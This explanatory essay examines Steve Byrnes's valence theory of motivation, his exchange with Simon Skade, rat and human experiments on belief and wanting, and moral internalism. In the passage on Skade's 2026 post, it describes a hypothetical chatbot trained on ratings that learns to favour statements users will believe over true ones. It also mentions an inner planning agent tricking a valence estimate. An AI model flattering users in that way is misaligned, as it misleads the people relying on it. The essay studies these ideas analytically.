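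Byrnes's second example uses a claim that can't be doubted, because it is true by definition. He gave it in 2025 in a comment exchange with Simon Skade under *steve2152's Shortform*, his page for short notes. Suppose he defines "my utility" as the fraction of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons. In decision theory, utility usually means how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards, so the name suggests something the agent should want. If the world had only ten shirts and four of them had an odd number of buttons, Byrnes's utility would be 0.4, and he could raise it to 0.5 by sewing one button onto one of the other six. He would know exactly how to increase his utility, but he says that the idea would feel pointless and that he wouldn't do it, since nothing connects odd numbers of buttons with any of his innate drives.

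### What a reason adds

Belief still strongly affects what people do. Byrnes gives the example of a plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the sweets inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will work, and a person can't decide to expect success, any more than someone at a desk can sincerely believe that they are scuba diving. When they think about the plan, the concept "me eating sweets" is strongly active if they expect to be eating sweets in a few minutes, but only weakly active if they doubt that the plan will work or expect it to take six hours. That concept has reliably come before reward in the past, so the valence guess rises with its activity, without any need to assess the lock.

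The same reasoning applies to principle X. Suppose, with invented numbers, that justice for the oppressed has a valence of +8, and that following X would mean giving up free Saturdays, which has a valence of −4 and a weight of 0.3. X itself has a valence of 0. A listener who is convinced that X will bring justice might give justice a weight of 0.5 when thinking about following X, for a total of 0.5 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = +2.8. A listener who doubts it might give justice a weight of only 0.1, for a total of −0.4. Good evidence that X works can therefore turn a refusal into a decision to help, although the listener likes justice no more than before. Proving that a pair of trousers has seven belt loops can't have this effect, because belt loops have a valence of 0 and multiplying that by any weight gives 0.

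So an argument of this kind works only if the listener believes the link and already likes or dislikes the end point. Byrnes traces the liking for justice to innate social drives, such as those behind compassion, revenge and the wish for status. He says that wanting justice for the oppressed is basically the same kind of desire as wanting to sit down after standing too long, although the second comes mainly from a drive to save energy. A person can care about justice even if they never find an answer to why it is good that would satisfy a philosopher.

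### Agreeing with a rule and repeating it

People often say sincerely that something is bad and go on doing it. *Valence & Normativity* explains this by treating speech as an action with its own valence. When someone says "I'm going to quit smoking", they are mainly thinking about saying those words to a listener. The listener's likely reaction is a prominent part of that thought, while the discomfort of quitting is remote. The person can therefore like the idea of saying they will quit without liking the idea of quitting.

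In Byrnes's example, a smoker wants a cigarette and also dislikes having the urge. The thought of lighting up has positive valence when the smoker thinks about the taste and feel of smoking, but negative valence when they picture themselves from outside, as a person who is failing to quit. Both kinds of thought will probably come up at different times, and what the smoker does depends partly on how strong each one is. Telling the smoker again that cigarettes are bad may briefly bring the negative thought to mind without making the positive one any less attractive.

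Byrnes defines a person's "values" as more or less what the person says they are when asked, so a man can value being a good friend and still be a bad one. Byrnes would still expect such a man to feel bad about his conduct, deny it, avoid the subject or find an excuse. If he did none of these, Byrnes would conclude that he did not really hold the value. Sincere agreement with a rule is therefore a sign that a person likes the thought of being someone who keeps it, but it is much weaker evidence that they dislike what the rule forbids.

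### Could a brain learn to follow its own verdicts?

Skade, who comments as Towards_Keeperhood, raised the most serious objection to this argument. He first suggested that a second planning agent might form inside the world model and trick the valence guess into approving its plans. Byrnes thought this unlikely because programmers building a world model as one part of a larger system would probably design it to search through plausible models of the world, not through all possible programs, some of which are planning agents.

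Skade then proposed a version with no hidden agent. The valence guess is fairly simple and has been trained on situations the agent has met, while the world model can also make predictions about unfamiliar ones. The world model includes beliefs about the agent's goals and how well a plan would serve them. Skade suggested that the valence guess might learn to follow these beliefs. This can be called "trust", but it means only that the guess goes up when the world model rates a plan as good and down when it rates a plan as bad.

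He described how such trust might develop. An agent with a hard problem asks itself what it is trying to achieve and answers "X". Plans made with X in mind turn out better, so asking the question gains positive valence. Later the agent starts checking whether each plan would achieve X. This catches mistakes that the valence guess missed, so checking gains positive valence too. Over time the results of these checks predict later valence better than the old guess did, and learning shifts the guess towards them. X would then be stored as a belief but still determine what the agent did. If this can happen, someone could change an agent's behaviour just by convincing it that odd belt loops are bad.

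Skade also argued that long-range planning may require something like this. He said he worked mainly to bring about a future in which happy people fill the galaxies, but didn't usually picture it while working. A person can't keep a long chain of steps in mind, so the world model might store an estimate of how much each subgoal contributes to the final goal, and the valence guess might follow that estimate. Also, the thought of saving 1,000 lives doesn't have 1,000 times the valence of the thought of saving one, yet people can work out which of two projects would save more lives and choose that one.

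### Why the trust needs reward

Byrnes accepted more of this than Skade had expected, agreeing that the valence guess adds up the valences of a plan's parts without understanding the plan. Those parts can include judgements about the plan, such as "I will fail at my goals", which would acquire negative valence through experience, or "this has high expected utility". A person who had come to like the concept of high expected utility would, other things being equal, tend to do whatever they calculated to have high utility, at least while they were thinking about it. Byrnes gave the shirt-button example in reply to the further suggestion that what counts as high utility could be independent of innate drives.

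He suggested that a single concept, such as "I'm following the instructions", can stand for many steps of a long plan. He also thinks that people rarely take the first step of a long plan purely for its distant results. Someone saving for a car, for example, can already enjoy the social reward of telling friends about it.

Skade asked how a high probability of an AI catastrophe could ever acquire negative valence, since it is only a number. Byrnes answered that people may pick up the attitude from others or connect the number with things that innate drives already mark as bad, such as physical pain or the loss of friendship. The fraction of shirts with an odd number of buttons has no such connections.

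Skade's hardest case was a keeper, an expert reasoner from fiction who estimates the expected utility of every action and even every thought. Skade argued that if the keeper's training had rewarded good reasoning, good reasoning would have positive valence, and the keeper could then apply it to almost any goal. Byrnes replied that Skade seemed to be imagining an agent that stops learning after training, whereas a brain keeps learning. He gave the example of a woman who has always liked jazz but gets no pleasure from a record she plays while depressed. She turns it off, having learned that there is no point in playing jazz in that mood.

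Invented numbers show what the same process would do to trust in verdicts. Suppose someone's upbringing has given the concept "things called good" a value of 5, and that from now on nothing rewarding ever follows when they act on it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each disappointment changes the value by

V ← V + 0.1 × (0 − V) = 0.9V

The value falls to 4.5 after one disappointment, 4.05 after two, about 1.7 (5 × 0.9¹⁰) after ten, and below 0.5 after 22.

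The effect on behaviour can come much sooner. Suppose a shopper has heard that an even number of belt loops is good and considers walking to a second shop to find trousers with an even number. In this thought, the loops have weight 0.5 and valence 0, the walk has weight 0.3 and valence −3, and "things called good" has weight 0.2. At first "things called good" has valence 5, so the total is 0 − 0.9 + 1.0 = +0.1, and the shopper goes. After two disappointments its valence is 4.05, so the total is 0 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09, and the shopper stays at home.

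People keep trusting verdicts if reward follows often enough. If one verdict in five led to a reward of 10 and the others led to nothing, the learned value of a verdict would settle at around 2. If half of them led to that reward, the value would stay near 5. People could also learn different values for different speakers, such as a doctor whose warnings usually prove right and a stranger who comments on their clothes. Since the doctor's warnings have mostly led to something that mattered to the patient, a new warning may put the patient off a food before they know what is wrong with it.

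Some evidence suggests that brains learn in roughly this way. According to Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the errors in temporal-difference learning. This doesn't show that anyone has a stored value for "things called good". The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv even dispute that the brain contains economic values. In a quick comment on their paper in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes agreed that eating a particular sandwich has no predicted reward in itself, since he attaches predictions of reward to thoughts and not to objects or events. On his view, the 5 in the example would belong to one component of a thought and would matter only when that component was active.

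The calculation also assumes that innate drives react to the disappointing result. Trust in verdicts should fade on subjects like food or music, where these drives do react to the results. On subjects where they never react, it could last indefinitely, like the enthusiast's liking for the moon.

Verdicts that something is bad may also last longer than verdicts that something is good. A person who trusts a recommendation tests it by trying the thing, but one who trusts a warning stays away and may never discover that the thing was harmless. Byrnes made a similar point in a separate discussion of agents with mistaken learned values. He expects agents to correct most of these mistakes by acting on them and getting a different reward than they expected. The exceptions involve actions that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids.

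### What the exchange settled

Skade accepted that the world model predicts a plan's outcomes and the valence guess evaluates them, and said that parts of his earlier argument had been confused. He agreed that in humans the motivation for long-term work probably comes from social reward rather than from a valence guess that copies expected-utility calculations. He also accepted Byrnes's argument against the idea that a keeper could pursue almost any goal for the pleasure of reasoning well.

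Skade still thought that impressive long-range results come mainly from the world model's estimates. Someone may compare two research plans because people they admire would approve of the comparison, but the estimates then determine which plan they choose. Byrnes answered that people use the estimates to judge which plan lowers the risk of catastrophe more, while valence makes a lower risk seem better than a higher one. Both descriptions can be true of most human decisions, but they lead to different expectations about an agent that reasons its way into situations where reward has never corrected it. Skade's example was the conclusion that sentient minds matter whether they run on flesh or on a computer. He doubted that any innate drive would react to a suffering program that a person knew about only through abstract reasoning. Byrnes thought one would, because human social drives respond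 to thoughts, and believing that the program is suffering could be enough.

Skade was also unsure whether imagining someone's admiration produces innate reward, as Byrnes proposes. It seemed simpler to him for a drive to respond only to real admiration and for the valence guess to learn to predict it. A study by Aroma Dabas, Roland Benoit and colleagues shows that people learn from imagined experiences much as they do from actual ones, according to CU Boulder, where Benoit works. That makes it more plausible that imagined admiration could change what a person wants, but it doesn't show whether an innate drive responds to the imagined scene or whether learned predictions are enough.

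In January 2026 Skade returned to the subject in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, where he accepted Byrnes's account of social reward in humans. For an AI without human social drives, he expects the critic, which corresponds to the valence guess, to follow whichever parts of the model's thoughts predict reward best. He imagines a chatbot that gets its reward from human ratings. Its world model contains beliefs about what is true and about what the user thinks is true. The user gives a false statement a low rating only after noticing that it is false, and may also give a low rating to a true statement that looks wrong. The user's opinion therefore predicts reward better than the truth does, so the critic learns to follow the user's judgement and favour statements the user will believe. Skade says that this thought experiment does not describe how current language models work.

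### How a dislike can still develop

Someone who believes that odd-looped trousers are bad, and doesn't mind wearing them, could still come to dislike them in several ways.

- They may infer a connection with something they already dislike. If they learn that the only factory making odd-looped trousers mistreats its workers, their sympathy for the workers can put them off the trousers. Anyone who hoped to argue an AGI into caring about people would depend on this route.
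- They may have learned to trust verdicts of this kind, either from a particular speaker or in general. In the broadest case they like goodness as such and want to do whatever turns out to be good.
- They may have a bad experience of their own. If the trousers slip down in public, innate drives react while the trousers are on the person's mind, and the valence guess falls whether or not anyone has ever called odd loops bad.
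- They may get social reward for sharing the attitude. If people they admire look down on odd loops, the thought of those people's approval can make even loops attractive and odd ones unattractive.
- In an AGI, an engineer could change the valence of a concept directly, without persuading the system of anything. The engineer would first have to find the right concept among everything the system had learned. Byrnes raised a similar difficulty about a rival theory, in which the world model labels one of its own variables as the agent's values and decisions automatically follow it. He asked how the label would come to be on that variable and not on some other.

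## Experiments on whether knowledge changes wanting

Laboratory experiments are a more direct test of whether knowledge changes wanting than Byrnes's thought experiments about belt loops and shirt buttons, because sharing his intuitions is not evidence about brains. The experimenter changes what an animal or a person knows, or what its body needs, and then measures what it goes after before it has any new experience of the thing itself.

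Researchers usually interpret the results in terms of two ways of computing value. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) illustrates both with a driver who always takes Exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol, then learns that the cheapest petrol is now off Exit 2. A model-free system stores, or caches, a value for each exit based on past rewards, so the driver would keep preferring Exit 1 until several expensive visits had lowered its value. A model-based system works out where each exit leads and what that outcome is worth now, so the driver would prefer Exit 2 as soon as they learned of the change.

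In Byrnes's theory, the valence guess resembles a cached value, but the thoughts it assesses can change as soon as the world model learns something. The theory therefore allows wanting to change at once in some cases and slowly in others.

### A salty cue that became attractive overnight

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, just before each squirt of a salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

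After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. More than four-fifths of them also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Some days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day.

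The rats' motivation changed from avoiding the lever to approaching it, although their belief about what it predicted did not change. They learned nothing new about this between the last day they avoided the lever and the first day they approached it.

Cached values that update slowly cannot produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lever has a stored value of −5 and that salt is now worth +5 to the rat. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, each taste of the salt closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the lever's value first rises above zero after the seventh taste. The rats approached the lever before the first taste. The lever test included no liquid, so a cached value could only have drifted up towards zero.

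Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula that allows for a sudden change. In one version, leaving out later rewards, it is

wanting = r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ reflects the present state of the body. If the state is the same as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value stands. If r is −3 and κ rises to 150, wanting becomes about −3 + 5 = +2. Multiplying r by κ would not work here, because no positive multiplier can make a negative value positive.

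Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that this formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. They also argue that the brain must have stored what the lever predicted, not just how bad it was. Stored values alone would not link a shortage of salt to the salt lever and no other.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes attributes the change to the Steering Subsystem. He proposes that a learned predictor signals that salt is coming, whether or not the rat needs it, and that innate circuitry responds to this signal according to the state of the body. Suppose the learned guess for the lever is −5, the innate drive supplies +8 in a rat short of sodium, and the override has a weight of 0.7. The formula for actual valence then gives 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 8 = +4.1, so the rat approaches without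 the learned guess having to change.

A 1982 study cited by Dayan and Berridge fits this explanation. Rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned cues when they developed an appetite for salt, so the revaluation does not depend on the neocortex. But Byrnes isn't certain of his account, and mentions an alternative that he thinks is less likely but worth checking. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary feed probably tasted slightly salty. Learning could therefore have made their valence guess positive for salt when the body lacks it, and this could have generalised to a much stronger solution.

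Salt deficiency can kill, so natural selection would have favored a circuit for dealing with it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about things that have no such circuit.

### Foods that rats had to taste again

Bernard Balleine, Anthony Dickinson and their colleagues found many cases in which a new bodily need did not change what rats worked for. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Sugar water should now have been the better reward, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

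In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) tested the effect of removing a need. They let 32 rats try a flavoured drink, half of them when thirsty and half when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, the experimenters gave half of each group free access to water. During the test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not find out by tasting the drink whether they still wanted it.

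| First tried the drink when | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats in the first row reliably pressed less than the others. Those in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed at least as much as thirsty rats because they had only ever had the drink while thirsty. With eight rats in each group, the differences among the other three rows may be due to chance. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both non-thirsty groups pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups.

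To test whether a general reluctance to press explained the 40%, Lopez and colleagues taught 24 rats to earn one drink with the lever and another with the chain. Each rat had tried one drink when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. When the rats later had free access to water, they worked less for the drink they had tried when not thirsty. They must have known which action earned which drink, but that knowledge guided them only when they had also tried the drink in their present state.

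The failure also occurs in the other direction. Rats that learned to press for food when well fed do not immediately press more when hungry, according to the 2022 review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*.

Byrnes suspects that the rats in the salt experiment needed no second taste mainly because of timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the liquid arrived as the lever retracted. A rat working for food, by contrast, has to press a lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily events, such as an imminent taste, fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the valence guess extends much further ahead. If so, the innate circuits for thirst would receive no sign of a coming drink while the rat was still at the lever. The rat would have to rely on its learned valence guess, which could take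 thirst into account only after the rat had drunk the liquid while thirsty.

Balleine's data support this. When he tested full rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry, they kept pressing it but rarely pushed open the flap to the food. The smell of food at the flap may explain the difference, but a 1995 follow-up also found that previous tasting mattered less for actions with almost immediate results. Another exception, for very dilute sugar water, has a different explanation. Rats needed no second taste of it, perhaps because it tasted like plain water, which they had often drunk when thirsty.

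A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows how a need can make an animal more active without directing it toward what it needs. In Byrnes's simplified version, a cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. A lever opened the salt door for some rats and the plain door for others, and the remaining door opened by itself from time to time. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although only one group had ever earned salt by pressing it. Rats pressed more if they had tasted the salt water more often in that cage. In Byrnes's explanation, the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and this expectation made whatever they were thinking of doing seem worthwhile.

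Drug studies also suggest that two processes are involved. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped reward cues from making rats work harder. But according to Dayan and Berridge, such drugs do not impair learning a food's new value by tasting it.

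### Foods that stay disgusting after an innocent meal

People can come to dislike a food that they have no reason to blame for making them sick. Byrnes describes conditioned taste aversion, in which nausea creates a dislike of whatever a person tasted a few hours earlier. One of his readers recognised the effect in a brother who liked mushrooms until, as a child, he ate them at a restaurant and got carsick later that day. He hated mushrooms intensely from then on, though the reader attributes the sickness to the winding mountain road they were driving on.

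On Byrnes's account, a simple learning rule links the taste to the nausea, and it does not depend on any beliefs about causes. Neurons that represent tastes may stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, and nausea during that time changes the response to those tastes. The rule is also selective, since rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting and to freeze at a sound that came before an electric shock, but do not learn the opposite pairings.

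The mushroom story is only a family anecdote, and it leaves out what the boy thought had made him ill. Dickinson told a more detailed story about himself, which Byrnes retells. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. What he knew about the wine did not stop the gagging. His body had already learned the disgust when he set out, but he still went looking for the fruit.

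Rats show the same division. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to work for a food, then made them ill after they ate it. In a later test without the food, only the rats that had tasted it again since the illness worked less for it. On Byrnes's account, tasting the food again produces disgust while the rat is thinking about the food, which lowers the valence guess. The lower guess then makes even the first step towards the food unattractive.

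In January 2026 Byrnes added that this account was too simple, at least for people. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn at the thought of it, so some bodily predictions must respond to a wider range of cues than the delay theory implies. Byrnes suggests that the brain has several predictors of nausea and that some can train others. Some might respond only to the fruit's actual smell, and others also to imagining it.

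### Preferences that change on hearing the news

Experimenters can change people's beliefs through words alone, without giving them anything to taste. In 2019 Kurdi and two colleagues found that such a change did not alter people's automatic preferences. They measured these preferences with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures with two keys and tend to be faster when something they like shares a key with pleasant words.

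Melnikoff and Kurdi first repeated this experiment with 751 volunteers, who chose between two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. Choosing one group led to one shape and a gain of 5 points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss of 5 points. Some volunteers then watched the two shapes exchange their outcomes, with neither group present. When asked afterwards to pick the group that would earn points, they chose the original winner less often than before, which means many of them had understood the change. But their scores on the implicit test were no different from those of people who had not seen the exchange.

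Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that the volunteers had judged the first group to be kinder, and that a change made without the group's knowledge gave the volunteers no reason to reconsider. The volunteers did rate the first group as more moral, whether or not they had seen the change. The average difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, so this explanation was plausible but needed a better test.

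The next experiment, with 989 people, replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds, which people are unlikely to think of as kind. Participants used one or the other to fuel a machine that gave a piglet food or water. One fuel produced what the piglet needed and made it grow, while the other made it shrink, and the biggest piglet would win a contest. After 20 trials, the experimenters told some participants that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. They told others that food and water had swapped effects. Both sets then watched ten demonstrations in which neither fuel appeared. Nothing changed for a third set.

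A final experiment, with 832 people, used the same game but a different implicit test, the Affect Misattribution Procedure. In this test, people see a picture of a pinecone or a seed for 75 milliseconds, then rate an abstract painting as pleasant or unpleasant. Liking the first picture tends to make the painting seem more pleasant. In the results below, a positive score means a preference for the fuel that originally made the piglet grow.

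| Measure | No change | New goal | New effects of food and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report (989 people) | 24.6 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Implicit Association Test (same experiment) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Self-report (832 people) | 29.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Affect Misattribution Procedure (same experiment) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A message and ten demonstrations in one online session changed these preferences. The preference on the Implicit Association Test fell by a little over 40%, and the self-reported preference fell by 61% to 77%. On the painting test, the preference disappeared. Automatic liking can therefore change without repeated reward.

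But no preference reversed, even though the other fuel was now the better choice. The results were the same when Melnikoff and Kurdi counted only the people who answered every question about the new situation correctly. These people knew which fuel would win and still felt somewhat warmer towards the old one. The experiments did not measure which fuel they would have chosen, because nobody played the second round.

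The participants also wanted to win throughout. The news changed which fuel would help them win, much as evidence about principle X can change someone's view of X if they already like justice. Nobody told them that pinecones were good in themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much being told this would have changed what they wanted.

Melnikoff and Kurdi mention other research that comes closer to testing this. After participants had formed a good opinion of someone, they read a single statement indicating that the person was immoral, and their automatic evaluation immediately went from positive to negative. If a moral verdict can have this effect, assertions are more powerful than the belt-loop example suggests. For most people, though, "immoral" brings to mind cruelty and betrayal, which they already dislike.

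### What a model-based account explains

A model-based account can easily explain the piglet experiments. The participants learned a new goal or a new fact, worked out which fuel now led to the prize and changed their evaluation. The remaining preference could come from cached values that had not been updated. Suppose each score combines a cached preference that stays the same with a model-based preference that reverses completely. Based on the scores after food and water exchanged effects, the model-based share would then be about 38% in the first set of self-reports, 22% in the Implicit Association Test and 43% in the painting test. These estimates assume complete reversal, but Melnikoff and Kurdi note that the model-based preference may have reversed only partly.

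The rat experiments are harder to explain this way, because predicting an outcome does not determine its value. A rat that relied on the remembered value of strong salt would expect only disgust and stay away from the lever. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have predicted the taste itself and then given it a new value based on their current state. This explanation is model-based, but it needs something very like Byrnes's innate circuitry to supply the new value.

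For food and drink that rats work for, the model may have to use remembered values, which would explain why the rats need a second taste. Dayan and Berridge also describe an alternative explanation by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, in which the model computes the new value, but with much uncertainty because the bodily state is new. The older cached value then controls behaviour until a taste reduces the uncertainty. In this explanation, the rats' knowledge changes their valuation immediately but does not yet control their behaviour.

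*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of tasting a food again depends on how long rats have trained. After very long training, rats may keep working for a food even when they have tasted it and no longer want it. The usual explanation is a cached habit. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the prediction may instead have become vague, so that an animal expects "something juicy" rather than the particular fruit that made it ill.

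All these versions of the model-based account keep some separation between belief and value. Beliefs about what leads to what can change as soon as new information arrives, but the value of the final outcome often depends on the body or on experience. The clearest support for Byrnes's separation therefore comes from the salt lever, where motivation reversed while the belief stayed the same, and from the rats that knew which action earned a drink but could not yet value the drink according to their thirst. Taste aversion also supports it, although the human evidence is anecdotal. The piglet game and the research on moral verdicts show how quickly a belief can affect liking when it links something to what people already care about.

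Byrnes doubts that it is useful to divide the brain into model-based and model-free learning. In his theory, a rat that thinks of pressing the lever and getting food responds to how appealing the food is now. After enough practice, the thought of pressing can acquire its own valence, and the rat presses without thinking of the food. His theory explains most of the same results as a model-based one, so these experiments don't show which is right.

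Melnikoff and Kurdi raise another possibility that combines fast learning with cached values. In an architecture called DYNA, a model generates imagined experiences between decisions, and a model-free system learns from them as if they were real. This resembles Byrnes's explanation of grudges, in which replaying a memory gradually spreads dislike. If people learn this way, their preferences should shift more when they have time to think between hearing the news and taking the test. Melnikoff and Kurdi have not yet tested this explanation.

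## Wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be

In the piglet game, news changed people's preferences because it affected a prize they already wanted. Moral arguments can also change what people do, often without offering a prize. The philosopher Michael Smith gives an example in *The Moral Problem* (1994). A friend convinces a woman who has always voted for the libertarian party that it is right to vote for the social democrats instead, and she becomes motivated to do so. Smith thinks that motivation reliably follows judgement in this way in good and strong-willed people, and he asks why.

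On Byrnes's theory, the friend must have connected the social democrats with something the voter already likes, which could be the abstract concept "the right thing to do". The voter may have come to like this concept as a child, when people she admired praised those who did right. The friend's argument changes only the voter's beliefs, by convincing her that voting for the social democrats is the right thing to do. When she then thinks of voting for them, the concept is part of the thought and contributes its positive valence.

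### How much the voter has to like goodness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voting for the social democrats means higher taxes (weight 0.5, valence −2), a long queue (weight 0.2, valence −1) and "the right thing to do" (weight 0.3, valence v). The additive model then gives

0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.3v = 0.3v − 1.2

The total is positive only if v is greater than 4. If the voter likes goodness only weakly, with v = 2, the total is −0.6, so she can sincerely agree with her friend and still not want to vote for the new party.

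She could also vote as before. The queue is the same, but lower taxes contribute 0.5 × 2, so these two parts add up to +0.8. Before the conversation, this thought also included "the right thing to do". Now that part is either gone, leaving the total at 0.8, or is replaced by "the wrong thing to do", which might have a valence of −v.

| Liking for the right thing (v) | Social democrats | Libertarians, no longer "right" | Libertarians, now "wrong" |
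|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| 8 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −1.6 |

With v = 8 she changes her vote in either case. With v = 5 she changes it only if she now thinks of her old vote as wrong, so it could matter whether the friend praised one party or condemned the other.

The same liking can motivate her to act on many other beliefs. If someone later persuades her that she should give to charity or stop eating meat, her liking for "the right thing to do" motivates her to do so, without her first having to learn to like that particular action. This differs from a learned trust in other people's verdicts, because she may reach the conclusion alone.

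Her motivation toward the party at first comes from wanting to do right, but it can become a liking for the party itself. If thinking of the party regularly leads her to think of doing right, the learning rule transfers some of the valence of doing right to the party. With v = 8 and the same learning rate as in the moon example, but no discounting, ten such thoughts raise the party's own valence from 0 to about 5.2. If another friend then argues her out of her new view, she immediately stops thinking of supporting the party as "the right thing to do", but she still likes the party. The theory therefore predicts that long-standing converts will be harder to win back than recent ones, even when the arguments convince them equally.

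### Can someone judge an act right and not care?

Philosophers disagree about whether v could be 0 in someone who sincerely makes moral judgements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains, motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists hold that someone can, usually because they think a judgement motivates people only if they also have a relevant desire, which some people may lack. That desire could still be very common, for instance if it came from a capacity for sympathy that most humans share.

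Internalists accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation, and most make exceptions for conditions such as depression. Smith says the connection between moral judgement and motivation holds in people who are practically rational, while James Dreier says it holds in people who are psychologically normal. Deferred internalism is a looser version. Suppose an aid worker decides after 20 years that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help the sick and poor but no longer feels any motivation to do so. On this version, her judgement still counts as moral because her earlier judgements did motivate her. The additive model can explain her case without an extra condition, since the valence of a concept can fall while the belief stays the same.

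The two sides also argue about the amoralist, who makes moral judgements without caring about them. Wallace (2001) discusses Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick, who appears good at moral thinking but shows no tendency to act on his conclusions. Internalists often reply that such people use moral words only in "inverted commas", to report what others call wrong. For example, a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might tell the judge he knows what he did was wrong, meaning only that others call it wrong. Svavarsdóttir answers with a simpler explanation, that Patrick believes what he says and doesn't care. Anyone who rules this out has to justify doing so without assuming internalism.

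In the additive model, Patrick's v is close to 0. The theory is therefore externalist if a moral judgement is a belief in the world model, but people may use "moral judgement" more broadly. The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites a study in which participants read about two marijuana smokers. One says smoking marijuana is wrong, but feels no guilt and has no negative attitude to others who smoke it. The other says it isn't wrong, but feels guilty and dislikes it in others. Most participants concluded that only the second smoker really thinks it is wrong.

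The participants apparently trusted the smokers' feelings more than their words. If "thinking it wrong" normally includes something like negative valence, internalism may be roughly true of what people call moral judgement but false of the belief alone. Other evidence suggests that people don't consistently use the phrase this way. Strandberg and Björklund report in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* that lay people's intuitions lend surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism.

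### Whether wanting rightness as such is a fetish

Smith argues that externalists can explain why the voter switched only by giving an unattractive picture of good people. They have to appeal to a desire she had before the conversation. Her desire to vote libertarian doesn't explain the switch, because it could have continued after her belief changed. Smith thinks only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, could have led her to switch. He calls caring about nothing else a fetish or a moral vice. In his view, good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love.

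Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the distinction with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may want some sloop or other (a *de dicto* desire) or one particular boat (a *de re* desire). The voter's desire is *de dicto* if she wants to do whatever is right, and *de re* if she cares directly about something that makes the social democrats the right choice, such as less child poverty. In Byrnes's terms, the valence belongs to the concept of rightness in the *de dicto* case and to the concept of child poverty in the *de re* case.

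Smith's example of a fetishist is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger and wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right. Suppose that in the thought of rescuing her, her safety has a weight of 0.7, and "the right thing to do" has a weight of 0.3 and a valence of 6. If her safety has a valence of 9 for an ordinary husband, his total is 6.3 + 1.8 = 8.1, and he would save her even if "the right thing to do" contributed nothing. For Smith's man, her safety has a valence of 0, so his total of 1.8 comes entirely from a moral belief that a clever argument might change.

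Svavarsdóttir thinks that good people want to be moral, but that this is not their only moral desire. Like the ordinary husband, they can also care about honesty, fairness and other people for their own sake. Someone who first helps a neighbour out of a desire to be moral may later want to help even when they aren't thinking about morality. The voter's liking for her new party would develop in the same way under the learning rule.

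David Copp, another externalist, suggests that good people might be disposed to want whatever they judge to be right, without needing a general desire for rightness. In Byrnes's theory, this disposition is hard to distinguish from a liking for rightness, because a positive valence on "the right thing to do" is itself a disposition to find an action appealing once one judges it right.

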